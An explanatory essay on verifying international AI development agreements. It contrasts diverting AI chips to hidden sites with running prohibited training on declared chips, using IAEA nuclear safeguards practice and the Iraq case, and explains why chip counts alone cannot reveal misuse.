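# Diverting AI chips to hidden sites versus running prohibited training on declared chips

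## What counts as diversion and what counts as misuse

Verifying an AI agreement means checking that states and companies keep to agreed limits on AI development. Most proposals for such limits rely on hardware. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised processors, or AI chips, which are expensive, come from very few factories, and need enough space and electricity for outsiders to notice. Data and algorithms leave much smaller traces. An agreement can therefore restrict what anyone does with large numbers of chips, and inspectors can check the chips. A party that wants to cheat has two main options: diversion, which is moving chips to a place the inspectors don't know about, and misuse, which is running forbidden work on chips they have already counted. Nuclear inspectors use the same terms for the same two kinds of cheating.

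Diversion is moving declared chips to a hidden site to run prohibited training there, while misuse is running that training on chips that stay at their declared site. For example, a company might report a data centre and its 10,000 AI chips to an inspectorate and promise not to train any AI model above a certain size. Moving 500 of the chips to an unreported warehouse and training a larger model there would be diversion, which an inspector could detect by noticing the missing chips or finding the warehouse. It would be misuse if the company trained the larger model in the data centre instead. All 10,000 chips would still be there, so an inspector would have to find out what they were computing.

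### The nuclear definitions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and its name for this checking is safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, each member state without nuclear weapons accepts a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agreement covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including material that the state has failed to declare. In the current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) sets its inspectors three objectives under these agreements:

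- to detect any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared plants;
- to detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared plants;
- to detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole.

Diversion here means the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities, either to make nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". Misuse means the undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared plant. In the IAEA's example, an operator puts undeclared uranium targets into an inspected reactor, lets the neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and then removes the targets. All the declared fuel is still in place afterwards, so inspectors need evidence other than a stocktake. Undeclared material is material that a state had a duty to declare and place under safeguards but did not.

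These definitions are fairly new. In the previous edition, dated 2001, the IAEA (2002) counted as diversion both the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded plant and the use of a safeguarded plant to produce or process undeclared material. It also treated the uranium targets as a case of diversion. It applied the term misuse only to item-specific agreements, an older type that covers only the plants, equipment and material listed in them. Likewise, the objectives under comprehensive agreements were to detect diversion and to detect undeclared material and activities, with no separate objective for secret production inside a declared plant.

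The 2022 edition therefore narrowed the definition of diversion by reclassifying secret production as misuse. It also widened the definition to cover any material that the state ought to have under safeguards, and diversion no longer has to begin at a safeguarded plant.

A few months before that edition appeared, John Carlson, a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, had argued for an even wider meaning in *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson 2022). He holds that diversion is any use of nuclear material for a purpose the state has promised to avoid, and that nobody has to show that the material physically moved. His argument is partly historical. The IAEA's first definition, from 1961, covered the military use of "materials, facilities or equipment" that the agency had supplied, so using a supplied plant for military purposes counted as diversion from the start. The Non-Proliferation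 Treaty then referred to diversion "from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons", and the IAEA wrote its model safeguards agreement of 1972 to put that treaty into effect, so the word should mean the same in both.

The model agreement refers to material that a state is required to place under safeguards, whether or not the state has declared it. Carlson also argues that if only declared material could be diverted, a state could escape the ban on weapons by declaring nothing.

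On this reading, misuse is one kind of diversion. An operator who secretly makes plutonium for a bomb in a declared reactor has diverted material to a prohibited use, even if the plutonium never leaves the building. Carlson presents this as a correction to the 2001 glossary, which he criticizes for suggesting that diversion is the removal of declared material from a safeguarded plant. His criticism is only partly fair, because he quotes the half of the entry on removal and omits the half on secret production, which was already close to his own view.

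The dispute has legal consequences because the IAEA's Board of Governors may report a state to the United Nations Security Council if the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. Under a narrow definition, a state could argue that cheating inside a declared plant falls outside that clause. According to Carlson, the phrase "purposes unknown" means the agency does not have to prove that a bomb exists, which inspectors could hardly ever do. The Board still cannot treat every unexplained loss as a weapons programme, since the evidence has to make diversion more likely than not.

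Carlson's single broad category is more useful to a lawyer deciding whether a state has broken its commitments, but less useful to an inspector deciding where to look, because it combines two acts that leave quite different evidence. The IAEA's glossary does not settle which definition to use, since the agency states that the glossary has no legal status.

From here on, diversion means taking declared material or chips out of their declared place or use for a forbidden or unknown purpose, which for chips means moving them to an undeclared site. Misuse means forbidden or undeclared activity with declared material, plants or chips at a declared site. These definitions follow the 2022 edition, except that misuse here also covers forbidden work that an operator reports openly. Under comprehensive agreements, the IAEA limits misuse to undeclared activity. Undeclared chips are those that nobody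 ever declared. They have not strictly been diverted, but they end up in the same hidden sites as diverted chips, and inspectors have to find them in much the same way.

### A rule to break

Whether a computation is forbidden depends on the rule, and proposed rules for AI use a few technical terms. Current AI models consist largely of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to improve the model's performance. Inference runs a finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question, without changing the weights. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts are themselves inference, so reinforcement learning combines training and inference. A workload is any job that the chips run, whether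 training, inference or a weather simulation.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic steps in it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs each second. Nvidia's H100 AI chip, a common yardstick, performs 989 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers. An inspector can express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed.

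*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed rule available. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. They propose a draft treaty centred on the United States and China, and concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is a useful example because it gives specific numbers.

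The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ for further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer has to report the run in advance, hand over its code and data for review, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² need no permission. These limits are low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ban's threshold. They define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including reinforcement learning, so a developer could not escape the limit by calling the work something else.

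Under a separate article, any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each state must submit a register of these clusters with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them.

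The figure of 16 comes from a calculation about how long a small, unmonitored group of chips would need to reach the training limits. The time is the size of the run divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed that the run really achieves. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's speed to 1.98×10¹⁵ operations a second, and a utilisation of 50 per cent:

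10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98×10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

Someone with an undeclared cluster of about 16 chips, just under the limit, could reach the monitored band in a week. Reaching the banned size of 10²⁴, which is a hundred times larger, would take two years.

On the same assumptions, and if the chips share the work efficiently, the imagined company's 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. The 500 chips in the warehouse would need a little over three weeks, as would 500 chips left in their racks and set to the same task.

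The legal position does depend on whether the company moves the chips. Under the draft treaty, a company that diverts chips breaks the rules before any training starts, by moving them without notice and by setting up a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility. If it runs prohibited training on declared chips instead, its register entry stays accurate and it breaks only the limit on training. The draft also contains a rough counterpart to "purposes unknown", under which AI development that exceeds the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for.

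### Four checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts an IAEA framework to computing. Under the adapted framework, owners and users of large clusters declare both which clusters they own and what they run on them. Inspectors must then establish four things, which the table lists along with an example of how the imagined company could fail each one.

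| Check | What inspectors need to establish | How the company could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Reported work is reported truthfully | It reports a training run as inference |
| 1B | Reported work is allowed | It truthfully reports a run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2A | Declared clusters do no unreported work | It leaves the run out of its reports |
| 2B | No clusters are hidden | It trains in the warehouse |

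The four conditions are meant to be exhaustive. If every report is true, everything reported is allowed, the declared clusters did nothing else and no other clusters exist, then nobody has used large-scale computing to break the rules. In practice, inspectors will not be fully certain of each condition, so they will not be fully certain of the conclusion either.

Misuse can fail check 1A, 1B or 2A, and each failure leaves inspectors with different evidence. If a company files a false report (1A), inspectors can compare it with what the chips did. If it leaves a run out altogether (2A), they have no report to compare, so they have to establish how much computing the cluster did in total and see whether the reported work accounts for it. A run fails 1B when the company reports it truthfully but it breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues have in mind an operator who openly declares a model and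 hopes that nobody notices a missing approval, or who truthfully hands over training data that turns out to contain forbidden biological sequences. In these cases inspectors already have the facts and have to judge them correctly.

Diversion by itself fails only 2B. The 9,500 chips left in the data centre may be doing only permitted work, exactly as the company reports. If the company keeps reporting work for the 500 missing chips, those reports are false and also fail 1A, but they are a separate lie to cover the diversion.

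One kind of cheating is hard to classify as either diversion or misuse. Baker and colleagues point out that a hidden cluster can be an unlisted set of machines inside a data centre that inspectors already know, and they put this under 2B. The nearest nuclear case, undeclared uranium in a declared reactor, is misuse under the 2022 glossary. The classifications differ because nuclear inspectors deal with material that moves and plants that don't, while a chip has features of both. It can be counted, shipped and lost like uranium, but it can also make a forbidden product without being moved, as a reactor can. For chips, it is simplest to classify by the chip and ignore the building, so an unlisted rack counts as a hidden site even when it stands next to a listed one.

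A company that wants to avoid detection will choose the route on which inspectors are least likely to catch it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance on that route. Baker and colleagues note an exception. An operator could split one forbidden run between a hidden cluster and unreported hours on a declared one, keeping each part small enough to escape detection. They recommend that inspectors look for half the forbidden total of computing on each route.

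Other researchers draw the lines differently. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat finding the chips and checking that known chips are not doing a large training run as separate goals, with the second depending on the first. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish three problems: monitored facilities that break the agreement, new chips that never enter monitoring, and existing chips that inspectors have yet to find. In effect, they keep misuse as one problem and split 2B by the age of the chips. That is sensible for policy because inspectors can track new chips from the factory but have to search for old ones. Diverted chips fit this scheme less neatly because they are removed from monitoring and then become hidden capacity.

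Researchers already use the four checks to divide up technical work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, presents a method for recording a declared cluster's data traffic as a contribution to 1A and 2A, and does not cover hidden clusters.

These checks are difficult to combine with the draft treaty because Baker and colleagues designed them for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months, at the speed and utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the treaty's threshold for banned training and a thousand times its threshold for monitoring. The lower the limit, the smaller the violation inspectors must detect, and Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not be able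 to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Scher and colleagues rely instead on constant physical access to the chips, with inspectors on site. Where even that cannot give enough assurance, their draft requires the operator to switch the hardware off.

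## How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared production in declared plants

Under nuclear safeguards, the operator of each plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) compares this procedure to an audit. Such an audit can catch diversion, which leaves less material than the accounts record, but it can completely miss misuse, the undeclared production of material in a declared plant.

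### The material balance

An operator divides its plant into areas and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals, usually once a year, it also measures the stock in the area. It can then work out a figure called material unaccounted for, or MUF, which the IAEA glossary defines as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening stock, X is receipts and other increases, and Y is shipments and other decreases. The bracket is the amount that should be in the area, and PE, the closing stock, is the amount the operator found there. A positive MUF means that some material is missing.

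Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. An enrichment plant splits it into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of waste, called tails, with less. A very small, imaginary plant starts the year with 200 kg of uranium in store, receives 1,000 kg of natural uranium, and ships out 100 kg of reactor-grade product at 4.3 per cent and 900 kg of tails at 0.3 per cent. The table compares a year without cheating to one in which the operator removes 10 kg from the store and one in which it brings in another 500 kg without reporting it, enriches it and takes away everything that comes out.

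| Kilograms of uranium | Honest year | 10 kg diverted | 500 kg enriched in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock (PB) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Reported receipts (X) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported shipments (Y) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Closing stock (PE) | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| MUF | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The diverted uranium shows up in the accounts as 10 missing kilograms, but the secret batch doesn't show up at all, even though the plant did 50% more work than its operator reported. Recording the batch would not change the result, because it would add 500 kg to both X and Y. Operators also keep a separate account of uranium-235, and that balances too. The reported feed contained 7 kg of the isotope, of which 4.3 kg left in the product and 2.7 kg in the tails. Another 3.5 kg entered and left with the secret batch.

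The IAEA measures the seriousness of a loss in significant quantities, each of which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. To obtain that much in product enriched to 90 per cent, with tails at 0.3 per cent, an operator would need about 6.2 tonnes of natural uranium. A declared plant with enough capacity could process all of it between two stocktakes, and its material balance would still close.

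However, if the operator of the small plant had to take stock while the secret batch was still inside, the closing stock would be 700 kg and MUF would be minus 500 kg. Accountants record a negative MUF as a gain, and a gain that large would be as alarming as a loss. An operator who knows the date of the stocktake can avoid this, which is one reason for the IAEA to arrive with little warning.

Measurement error is a separate problem. Where material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. Where it is a gas, powder or liquid, some of it sticks to pipes and every instrument is slightly inaccurate, so inspectors expect a nonzero MUF. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent when an operator closes the balance at a uranium enrichment plant, and 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Kuperman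 and colleagues calculate that at a reprocessing plant handling 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, inspectors could have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. That is about 3.3 standard deviations, the margin they need to also keep false alarms to 5 per cent.

Better instruments would reduce this error and make diversion easier to detect, but they would not help detect the secret batch, because its operator never presents it for measurement. Similarly, a count of AI chips could be exact and still not reveal prohibited training on those chips.

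### How much plutonium a reactor can make

Operators can exploit the same gap in a reactor by irradiating undeclared uranium targets. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium after absorbing a neutron. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) explain in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that under the IAEA's first safeguards system, inspectors checked reactor fuel only by confirming that it was still at the reactor, which would not reveal such targets.

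A reactor's power limits how much plutonium it can make, which helps inspectors. A reactor running at one megawatt for a day produces 8.64×10¹⁰ joules of heat. Each fission releases about 3.2×10⁻¹¹ joules, so the reactor splits about 2.7×10²¹ atoms, or a little over a gram of uranium-235. Each fission also releases two or three neutrons. One has to cause the next fission, and others escape or end up in the structure and coolant. If uranium-238 absorbs about one neutron per fission, the reactor makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. Many designs make less, so this rate is a reasonable rough upper limit.

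The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg. At one gram per megawatt-day, a 25-megawatt reactor produces:

25 MW × 365 days × 1 g ≈ 9.1 kg

if it never stops, and 8 kg if it runs for 320 days in the year. The power here is the heat that the reactor gives off, not electricity.

The IAEA uses nearly the same limit. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm (1996), in *Safeguards at research reactors*, report studies showing that a research reactor below about 25 megawatts cannot make a significant quantity of plutonium in a year. Inspectors therefore assess whether each research reactor above 25 megawatts could make that much. At the time of the paper, the IAEA was inspecting about 180 research reactors and critical assemblies, which are test rigs that run at almost no power. About 10 were above the threshold and subject to extra checks.

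At these reactors, inspectors could use several procedures to rule out secret production of a significant quantity. They could analyse the reactor's design and operation, or confirm that it had been shut down or had run for too short a time to produce that much. Otherwise, they could use seals and cameras to establish that nobody had put in undeclared uranium or taken it out, or they could check whether the reactor's fuel consumption matched its declared operation. Extra uranium absorbs neutrons that the core would otherwise use, so the operator has to refuel sooner.

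The threshold is a sensible way to allocate inspectors, but a reactor's official power rating is not a physical limit. Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016) point out in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* that many reactors have large safety margins and could run above their rating, or for more hours than the operator declares. Inspectors therefore also need to know how much heat the cooling system can remove and how much power the reactor actually produced.

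The other weakness is that the detection goal is a full bomb's worth of plutonium made in one year. On the same assumptions, a 10-megawatt reactor would need to run for 800 days to make 8 kg, and a state may be content with much less. Known violations have mostly involved small amounts. Between 1984 and 1990, Libya irradiated several dozen undeclared targets, each containing grams of uranium, in its 10-megawatt research reactor. It separated plutonium from at least two of them, and the full extent of its nuclear programme did not come out until 2003.

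Reid and colleagues list six states that the IAEA reported to the Security Council for breaking their safeguards agreements between 1991 and 2010: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Many of these cases involved misuse of research reactors, although this was usually not the main reason for the report. Few of the experiments could have supplied enough material for a bomb, but they gave the state practice in handling irradiated uranium and extracting plutonium. An inspector who caught one early would have had reason to look for a larger programme. But under its standard criteria, the IAEA visited some reactors below 25 megawatts less than once a year.

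### Checking the plant as well as the material

To detect misuse, inspectors need evidence about what a plant can do and what it has been doing. They have five main ways to collect it, each suited to a different kind of evidence.

Design verification starts before the plant opens. The state describes the building, its equipment and the route that nuclear material takes through it, and inspectors check that the operator has built what the state described. They can return throughout the life of the plant, until they confirm that nobody could use it again. They can notice an extra pipe, an unexplained opening in the shielding or more cooling capacity than the declared work needs. Until the early 1990s, states had to provide the design description 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. The IAEA now asks for it as soon as the state decides to build. Design checks show only what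 an operator could do with the plant, so an operator who misuses the equipment without altering it will pass them.

Seals and cameras cover the time between inspections. Nobody can open a sealed container or door without leaving evidence, and some seals also record each opening electronically. Cameras record movements in places such as the pool where a reactor operator stores used fuel. Together, seals and cameras can reveal that somebody opened a closed route or moved a heavy container when neither was scheduled. A broken seal does not prove cheating, so inspectors then go back and measure the material.

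Seals are of little use on equipment that operators need every day. Reid and colleagues note that scientists at a research reactor may use its irradiation positions too often for inspectors to seal them. According to Kuperman and colleagues, a reprocessing plant has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that cameras and seals cannot cover large parts of it.

Environmental sampling can reveal work that ended long before inspectors arrived. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the particles on it. The operator has to explain any particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant that has declared only reactor-grade product, or traces of plutonium in a hot cell (a shielded room where technicians handle radioactive objects by remote control) with no declared plutonium work. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm consider the method effective even when an operator makes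 much less than a significant quantity in a year, because some material escapes during chemical processing however careful the staff are. However, the samples don't show how much material the operator made, and laboratory analysis takes time, so the result may come after the material has gone.

Inspectors can look for a secret batch of enriched uranium directly by entering centrifuge halls at short notice. Most modern enrichment plants use thousands of gas centrifuges, which operators link in groups called cascades. The IAEA must ordinarily give a week's notice of a routine inspection at a plant that enriches uranium to no more than 5 per cent. Under an arrangement called limited frequency unannounced access, inspectors can enter the cascade hall at short notice. They look at the pipework, measure radiation, take swabs and samples, and check seals. They aim to detect the loss or secret production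 of a significant quantity of uranium, including uranium enriched above the declared level. The limit on frequency is a concession to owners who want to protect their centrifuge designs. In 2004 Brazil kept large parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings, and it agreed on access with the IAEA only later that year.

Surprise also lets inspectors make fewer visits. Suppose an operator misuses a plant for a quarter of the year, and inspectors would recognise the misuse if they saw it. One visit on a random day has a 25 per cent chance of catching it, and four independent visits have a chance of 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. If the operator can stop and clean up before each visit, the chance falls towards zero unless the work has left traces. Advance notice therefore helps an operator hide misuse much more than it helps hide a large diversion, which is hard to reverse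 in an afternoon.

Inspectors can monitor a reactor's power to work out the most plutonium it could have made. Some monitors count neutrons outside the reactor's shielding. Others measure the flow of the cooling water and how much the reactor warms it. For example, 600 kg of water a second, warmed by 10 °C, carries away about 25 megawatts. Inspectors add up the readings over a year to get megawatt-days, from which they can estimate the plutonium. The IAEA describes using such a monitor to calculate a reactor's plutonium production and then adjusting how often inspectors visit. A low reading is strong evidence against large-scale production if nobody has tampered with the instrument, but after a high reading inspectors still have to find out where the plutonium went, since it may all be in declared fuel.

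Together, these methods close much of the gap that the material balance leaves, but less of it for small quantities. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm acknowledged that the IAEA found it harder to give assurance about undeclared production far below a significant quantity, such as 2 kg of plutonium a year or less. A later conference abstract, *New safeguards tools for research reactors*, notes that most historical cases of non-compliance involved research reactors and often came to light years later, showing that the safeguards there were insufficient for early detection.

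### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and gave the IAEA much wider powers to search the country. Over the next few years, the inspectors uncovered a planned diversion, a case of misuse and a network of undeclared plants.

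The planned diversion involved research reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from this fuel and build a single bomb. The fuel contained enough for one, including roughly 14 kg of highly enriched uranium that had never been in a reactor. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready needs one to three weeks to turn pure, unirradiated compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal bomb parts, and one to three months if the uranium is in irradiated fuel. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha in November 1990 and correctly reported that all the fuel was in place, since Iraq had not yet started to process it. Bombing in January 1991 ended the project, and Iraq did not disclose it until 1995.

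The misuse took place in a Soviet-supplied research reactor at the same site. Iraqi scientists made fuel from undeclared uranium, irradiated it in the reactor and separated about 5 grams of plutonium in a nearby laboratory. The 5-megawatt reactor could theoretically have made at most about 1.8 kg of plutonium a year, so the experiment produced less than 0.3 per cent of that limit. Inspectors missed it because the declared fuel was all there and the reactor was far too small to attract attention under a rule designed to detect production of 8 kg a year.

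Undeclared plants were by far the largest part of Iraq's effort. Iraq enriched uranium mainly with calutrons, machines that send a beam of uranium through a magnetic field and collect the lighter atoms, which follow a tighter curve. The United States had used them in the Second World War and later abandoned them as inefficient, so few people were looking for them. Iraq designed its plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to make about 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, and it was building a second one at Ash Sharqat. Its calutrons had produced a little over a kilogram of low-enriched uranium by the time of the Gulf War. Iraq was also developing gas centrifuges. The IAEA's inspectors knew nothing about these plants and had no declared material there to count.

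Which route was furthest along depends on the measure. The calutron programme had by far the most buildings, staff and equipment, but only eight of about 90 planned machines were running at Tarmiya in January 1991. Even at full output, the plant would have needed nearly two years to make one significant quantity. The reactor fuel was the shortest route to a bomb because it was already enriched, so Iraq needed only chemical processing and a working weapon design. The plutonium work was the least advanced, having produced less than a thousandth of a significant quantity.

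The main failure in Iraq was not finding hidden plants. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), concluded that making sure states had no undeclared plants was probably more important than small improvements in checks on declared ones. But parts of Iraq's programme were close to inspected buildings. In its booklet *Serving Nuclear Non-Proliferation* (2015), the IAEA acknowledges that Iraq concealed part of the effort within its declared nuclear programme. Inspectors at Tuwaitha went to the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and at that time they did not routinely enter neighbouring buildings.

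### Changes after Iraq

The IAEA responded at the end of 1993 with Programme 93+2, a reform plan meant to take two years. Safeguards had mainly tested whether a state's declaration was correct, by checking that declared material was present in the declared amounts. The programme aimed to test whether the declaration was also complete, by looking for anything it left out. The reform was more urgent because the IAEA had found evidence in 1992 that North Korea was hiding part of its past plutonium production.

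The IAEA could introduce some of the programme's new measures, including environmental sampling, earlier design information and satellite imagery, under existing agreements, and its Board endorsed this part in June 1995. Other measures needed new permission from each state. In 1997 the Board approved a standard text for granting it, the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement.

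A state that accepts the protocol must provide information about, and access to, its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste. It must also report fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Both requirements would have been relevant to Iraq, where the calutron plants had no declared uranium for the IAEA to track. Inspectors can also visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice, which can be as little as two hours if they are already there, and can take environmental samples beyond declared locations. The IAEA calls these visits complementary access.

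The protocol does not let inspectors search anywhere at any time. The IAEA may not check the additional information "mechanistically or systematically", and inspectors use complementary access selectively, to rule out undeclared activity or resolve a question. They made 78 complementary access visits in 2014, compared with more than 2,700 inspections and design checks, according to the IAEA booklet. They decide where to go partly from satellite images, trade records and intelligence from governments. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the IAEA's ability to find hidden plants would depend heavily on how much intelligence its member states were willing to share.

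States can also refuse the Additional Protocol. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in NEI Magazine, reports that 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements that year and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of the 137 had remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it had not finished assessing whether anything was undeclared.

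The other main change was in planning. The IAEA used to decide how often to inspect a plant mainly from the type of plant and the amount and type of material in it. It now plans for each state as a whole. Analysts first list the technically plausible ways the state could obtain enough material for a bomb, without judging whether it intends to. They then choose inspections and other checks that would detect steps along those routes. In an example from the IAEA glossary, a state takes spent fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts the plutonium in a declared plant and turns it into metal at an undeclared location. This route combines diversion, misuse and a hidden site, and inspectors might detect it at any of the three stages.

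This kind of planning can correct some of the faults in a fixed threshold. Reid and colleagues recommend treating a research reactor of any size as a possible step on many routes to a weapon, so a small reactor next to a chemistry laboratory might deserve more attention than its power alone would warrant. They also propose that operators report their activities frequently, and inspectors could check these reports by visiting with little or no notice.

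The IAEA has also used the state-wide approach to reduce some inspections. Once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may inspect certain declared plants less intensively, because diverted fuel is of little use without a secret plant to process it. Kuperman and colleagues object that this assumes the IAEA could find every secret plant in the country and that nobody would send the material to a second country for processing. Their objection is strongest for a state that could build a small plant quickly. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment gave priority to the search for hidden plants, but it also recognised that diverting material from declared plants would become attractive again if checks there deteriorated far enough.

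## Why a perfect chip count cannot reveal a prohibited training run

A chip count is an inventory of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. A real count could be incomplete, because some chips might be at hidden sites. If inspectors had a perfect count, with the serial number and correct location of every AI chip in the world at every moment, nobody could divert a chip without the inspectors noticing. But the count would do almost nothing to stop a company from running prohibited training on its declared chips, because it would not record what the chips were computing.

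### The argument from inventory

Only a few events change the number of chips at a site. Chips arrive from a factory or from another site, chips leave, and the operator retires the ones that fail. The inventory therefore follows an equation much like the nuclear material balance:

chips now = chips at the last count + arrivals − departures − retirements

A training run involves none of these events. The operator loads data and code, the chips do arithmetic for hours or weeks, and the operator saves the resulting weights to a disk. The chips stay in their racks throughout. Every term in the equation has the same value as if the chips had spent that time answering customers' questions, so the count is the same whether or not the run took place.

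A busy data centre will retire more chips than an idle one because heavy use wears them out. Permitted work wears them out too, so a high failure rate is at most evidence of heavy use.

Counting chips more often doesn't help either. At the imaginary enrichment plant, a well-timed stocktake would have found 500 kg of secret uranium. But inspectors could enter a data centre during a prohibited training run, check every serial number, and find nothing wrong.

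A perfect chip count can make inspectors slightly more suspicious that a company is misusing its declared chips. Suppose that before the count, they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the company is honest, a 10 per cent chance that it has diverted chips and a 10 per cent chance that it is misusing them. A perfect count that finds every chip rules out diversion. An honest company and a misusing one were both certain to pass, so the odds between them stay at eight to one, and the chance of misuse rises to 10 out of 90, or about 11 per cent.

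### Chips compared with uranium

Nuclear inspectors can rely heavily on material accounts because the material is both easy to track and hard to obtain. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. Obtaining enough weapon-usable material is also the hardest step in making a bomb, since design and assembly are relatively simple. Inspectors who know where all the material is have therefore covered the most important step.

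The hard step in making a large AI model is doing an enormous amount of computation. Inspectors can only count the chips that do it, because computation can't be sealed or inventoried. A reactor uses up uranium-235 and leaves plutonium and radioactive waste in its spent fuel, which inspectors can measure. By contrast, a chip that has spent a month on a prohibited run can then be used for other work, so the chip count stays the same.

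Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares AI chips to centrifuges rather than to uranium. The same types of centrifuge can make reactor-grade or weapons-grade uranium, depending on how the operator arranges them and how long they run. Counting centrifuges would not distinguish these uses, just as counting chips does not distinguish permitted training from prohibited training.

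Even so, hiding prohibited work is harder for a centrifuge operator than for someone training a model. Undeclared uranium has to enter the plant and enriched uranium has to leave it, and both can shed particles that environmental sampling detects. A training run takes in data and electricity, which permitted work also needs, and its output is a file. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte drive would hold 14 copies. Baker and colleagues, in a calculation about data storage, put the price of a drive that size at $90.

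Shavit notes that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, they can copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. A state needs another 25 kg of highly enriched uranium for each additional bomb, but a company can copy one forbidden model as many times as it likes. Late detection is therefore worth less for AI than for uranium, which inspectors may still be able to find after they discover it is missing. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that, under an agreement to limit AI, a system that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model gives information but no warning.

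Chips are hard to account for, but people propose counting them because the alternatives are worse. Data and algorithms leave too little physical trace. Baker and colleagues also consider electricity and water, which have many other uses, and researchers, who don't spend all their time on AI. High-end chips are specialised and bulky, so inspectors can track them without having to watch much else.

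A chip count is also one of the less intrusive things to ask for, because it covers only what a company owns. Details of what the chips are doing include the model's weights and the developer's algorithms, which a rival could use directly. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and a list of data centres seems no more sensitive.

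### What a count does limit

A count does tell inspectors the most computing that an owner could have done. The formula rearranges the earlier calculation of how long a training run takes:

computation = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. At a utilisation of 40 per cent, the data centre performs

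100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4×10¹⁹ FLOP a second.

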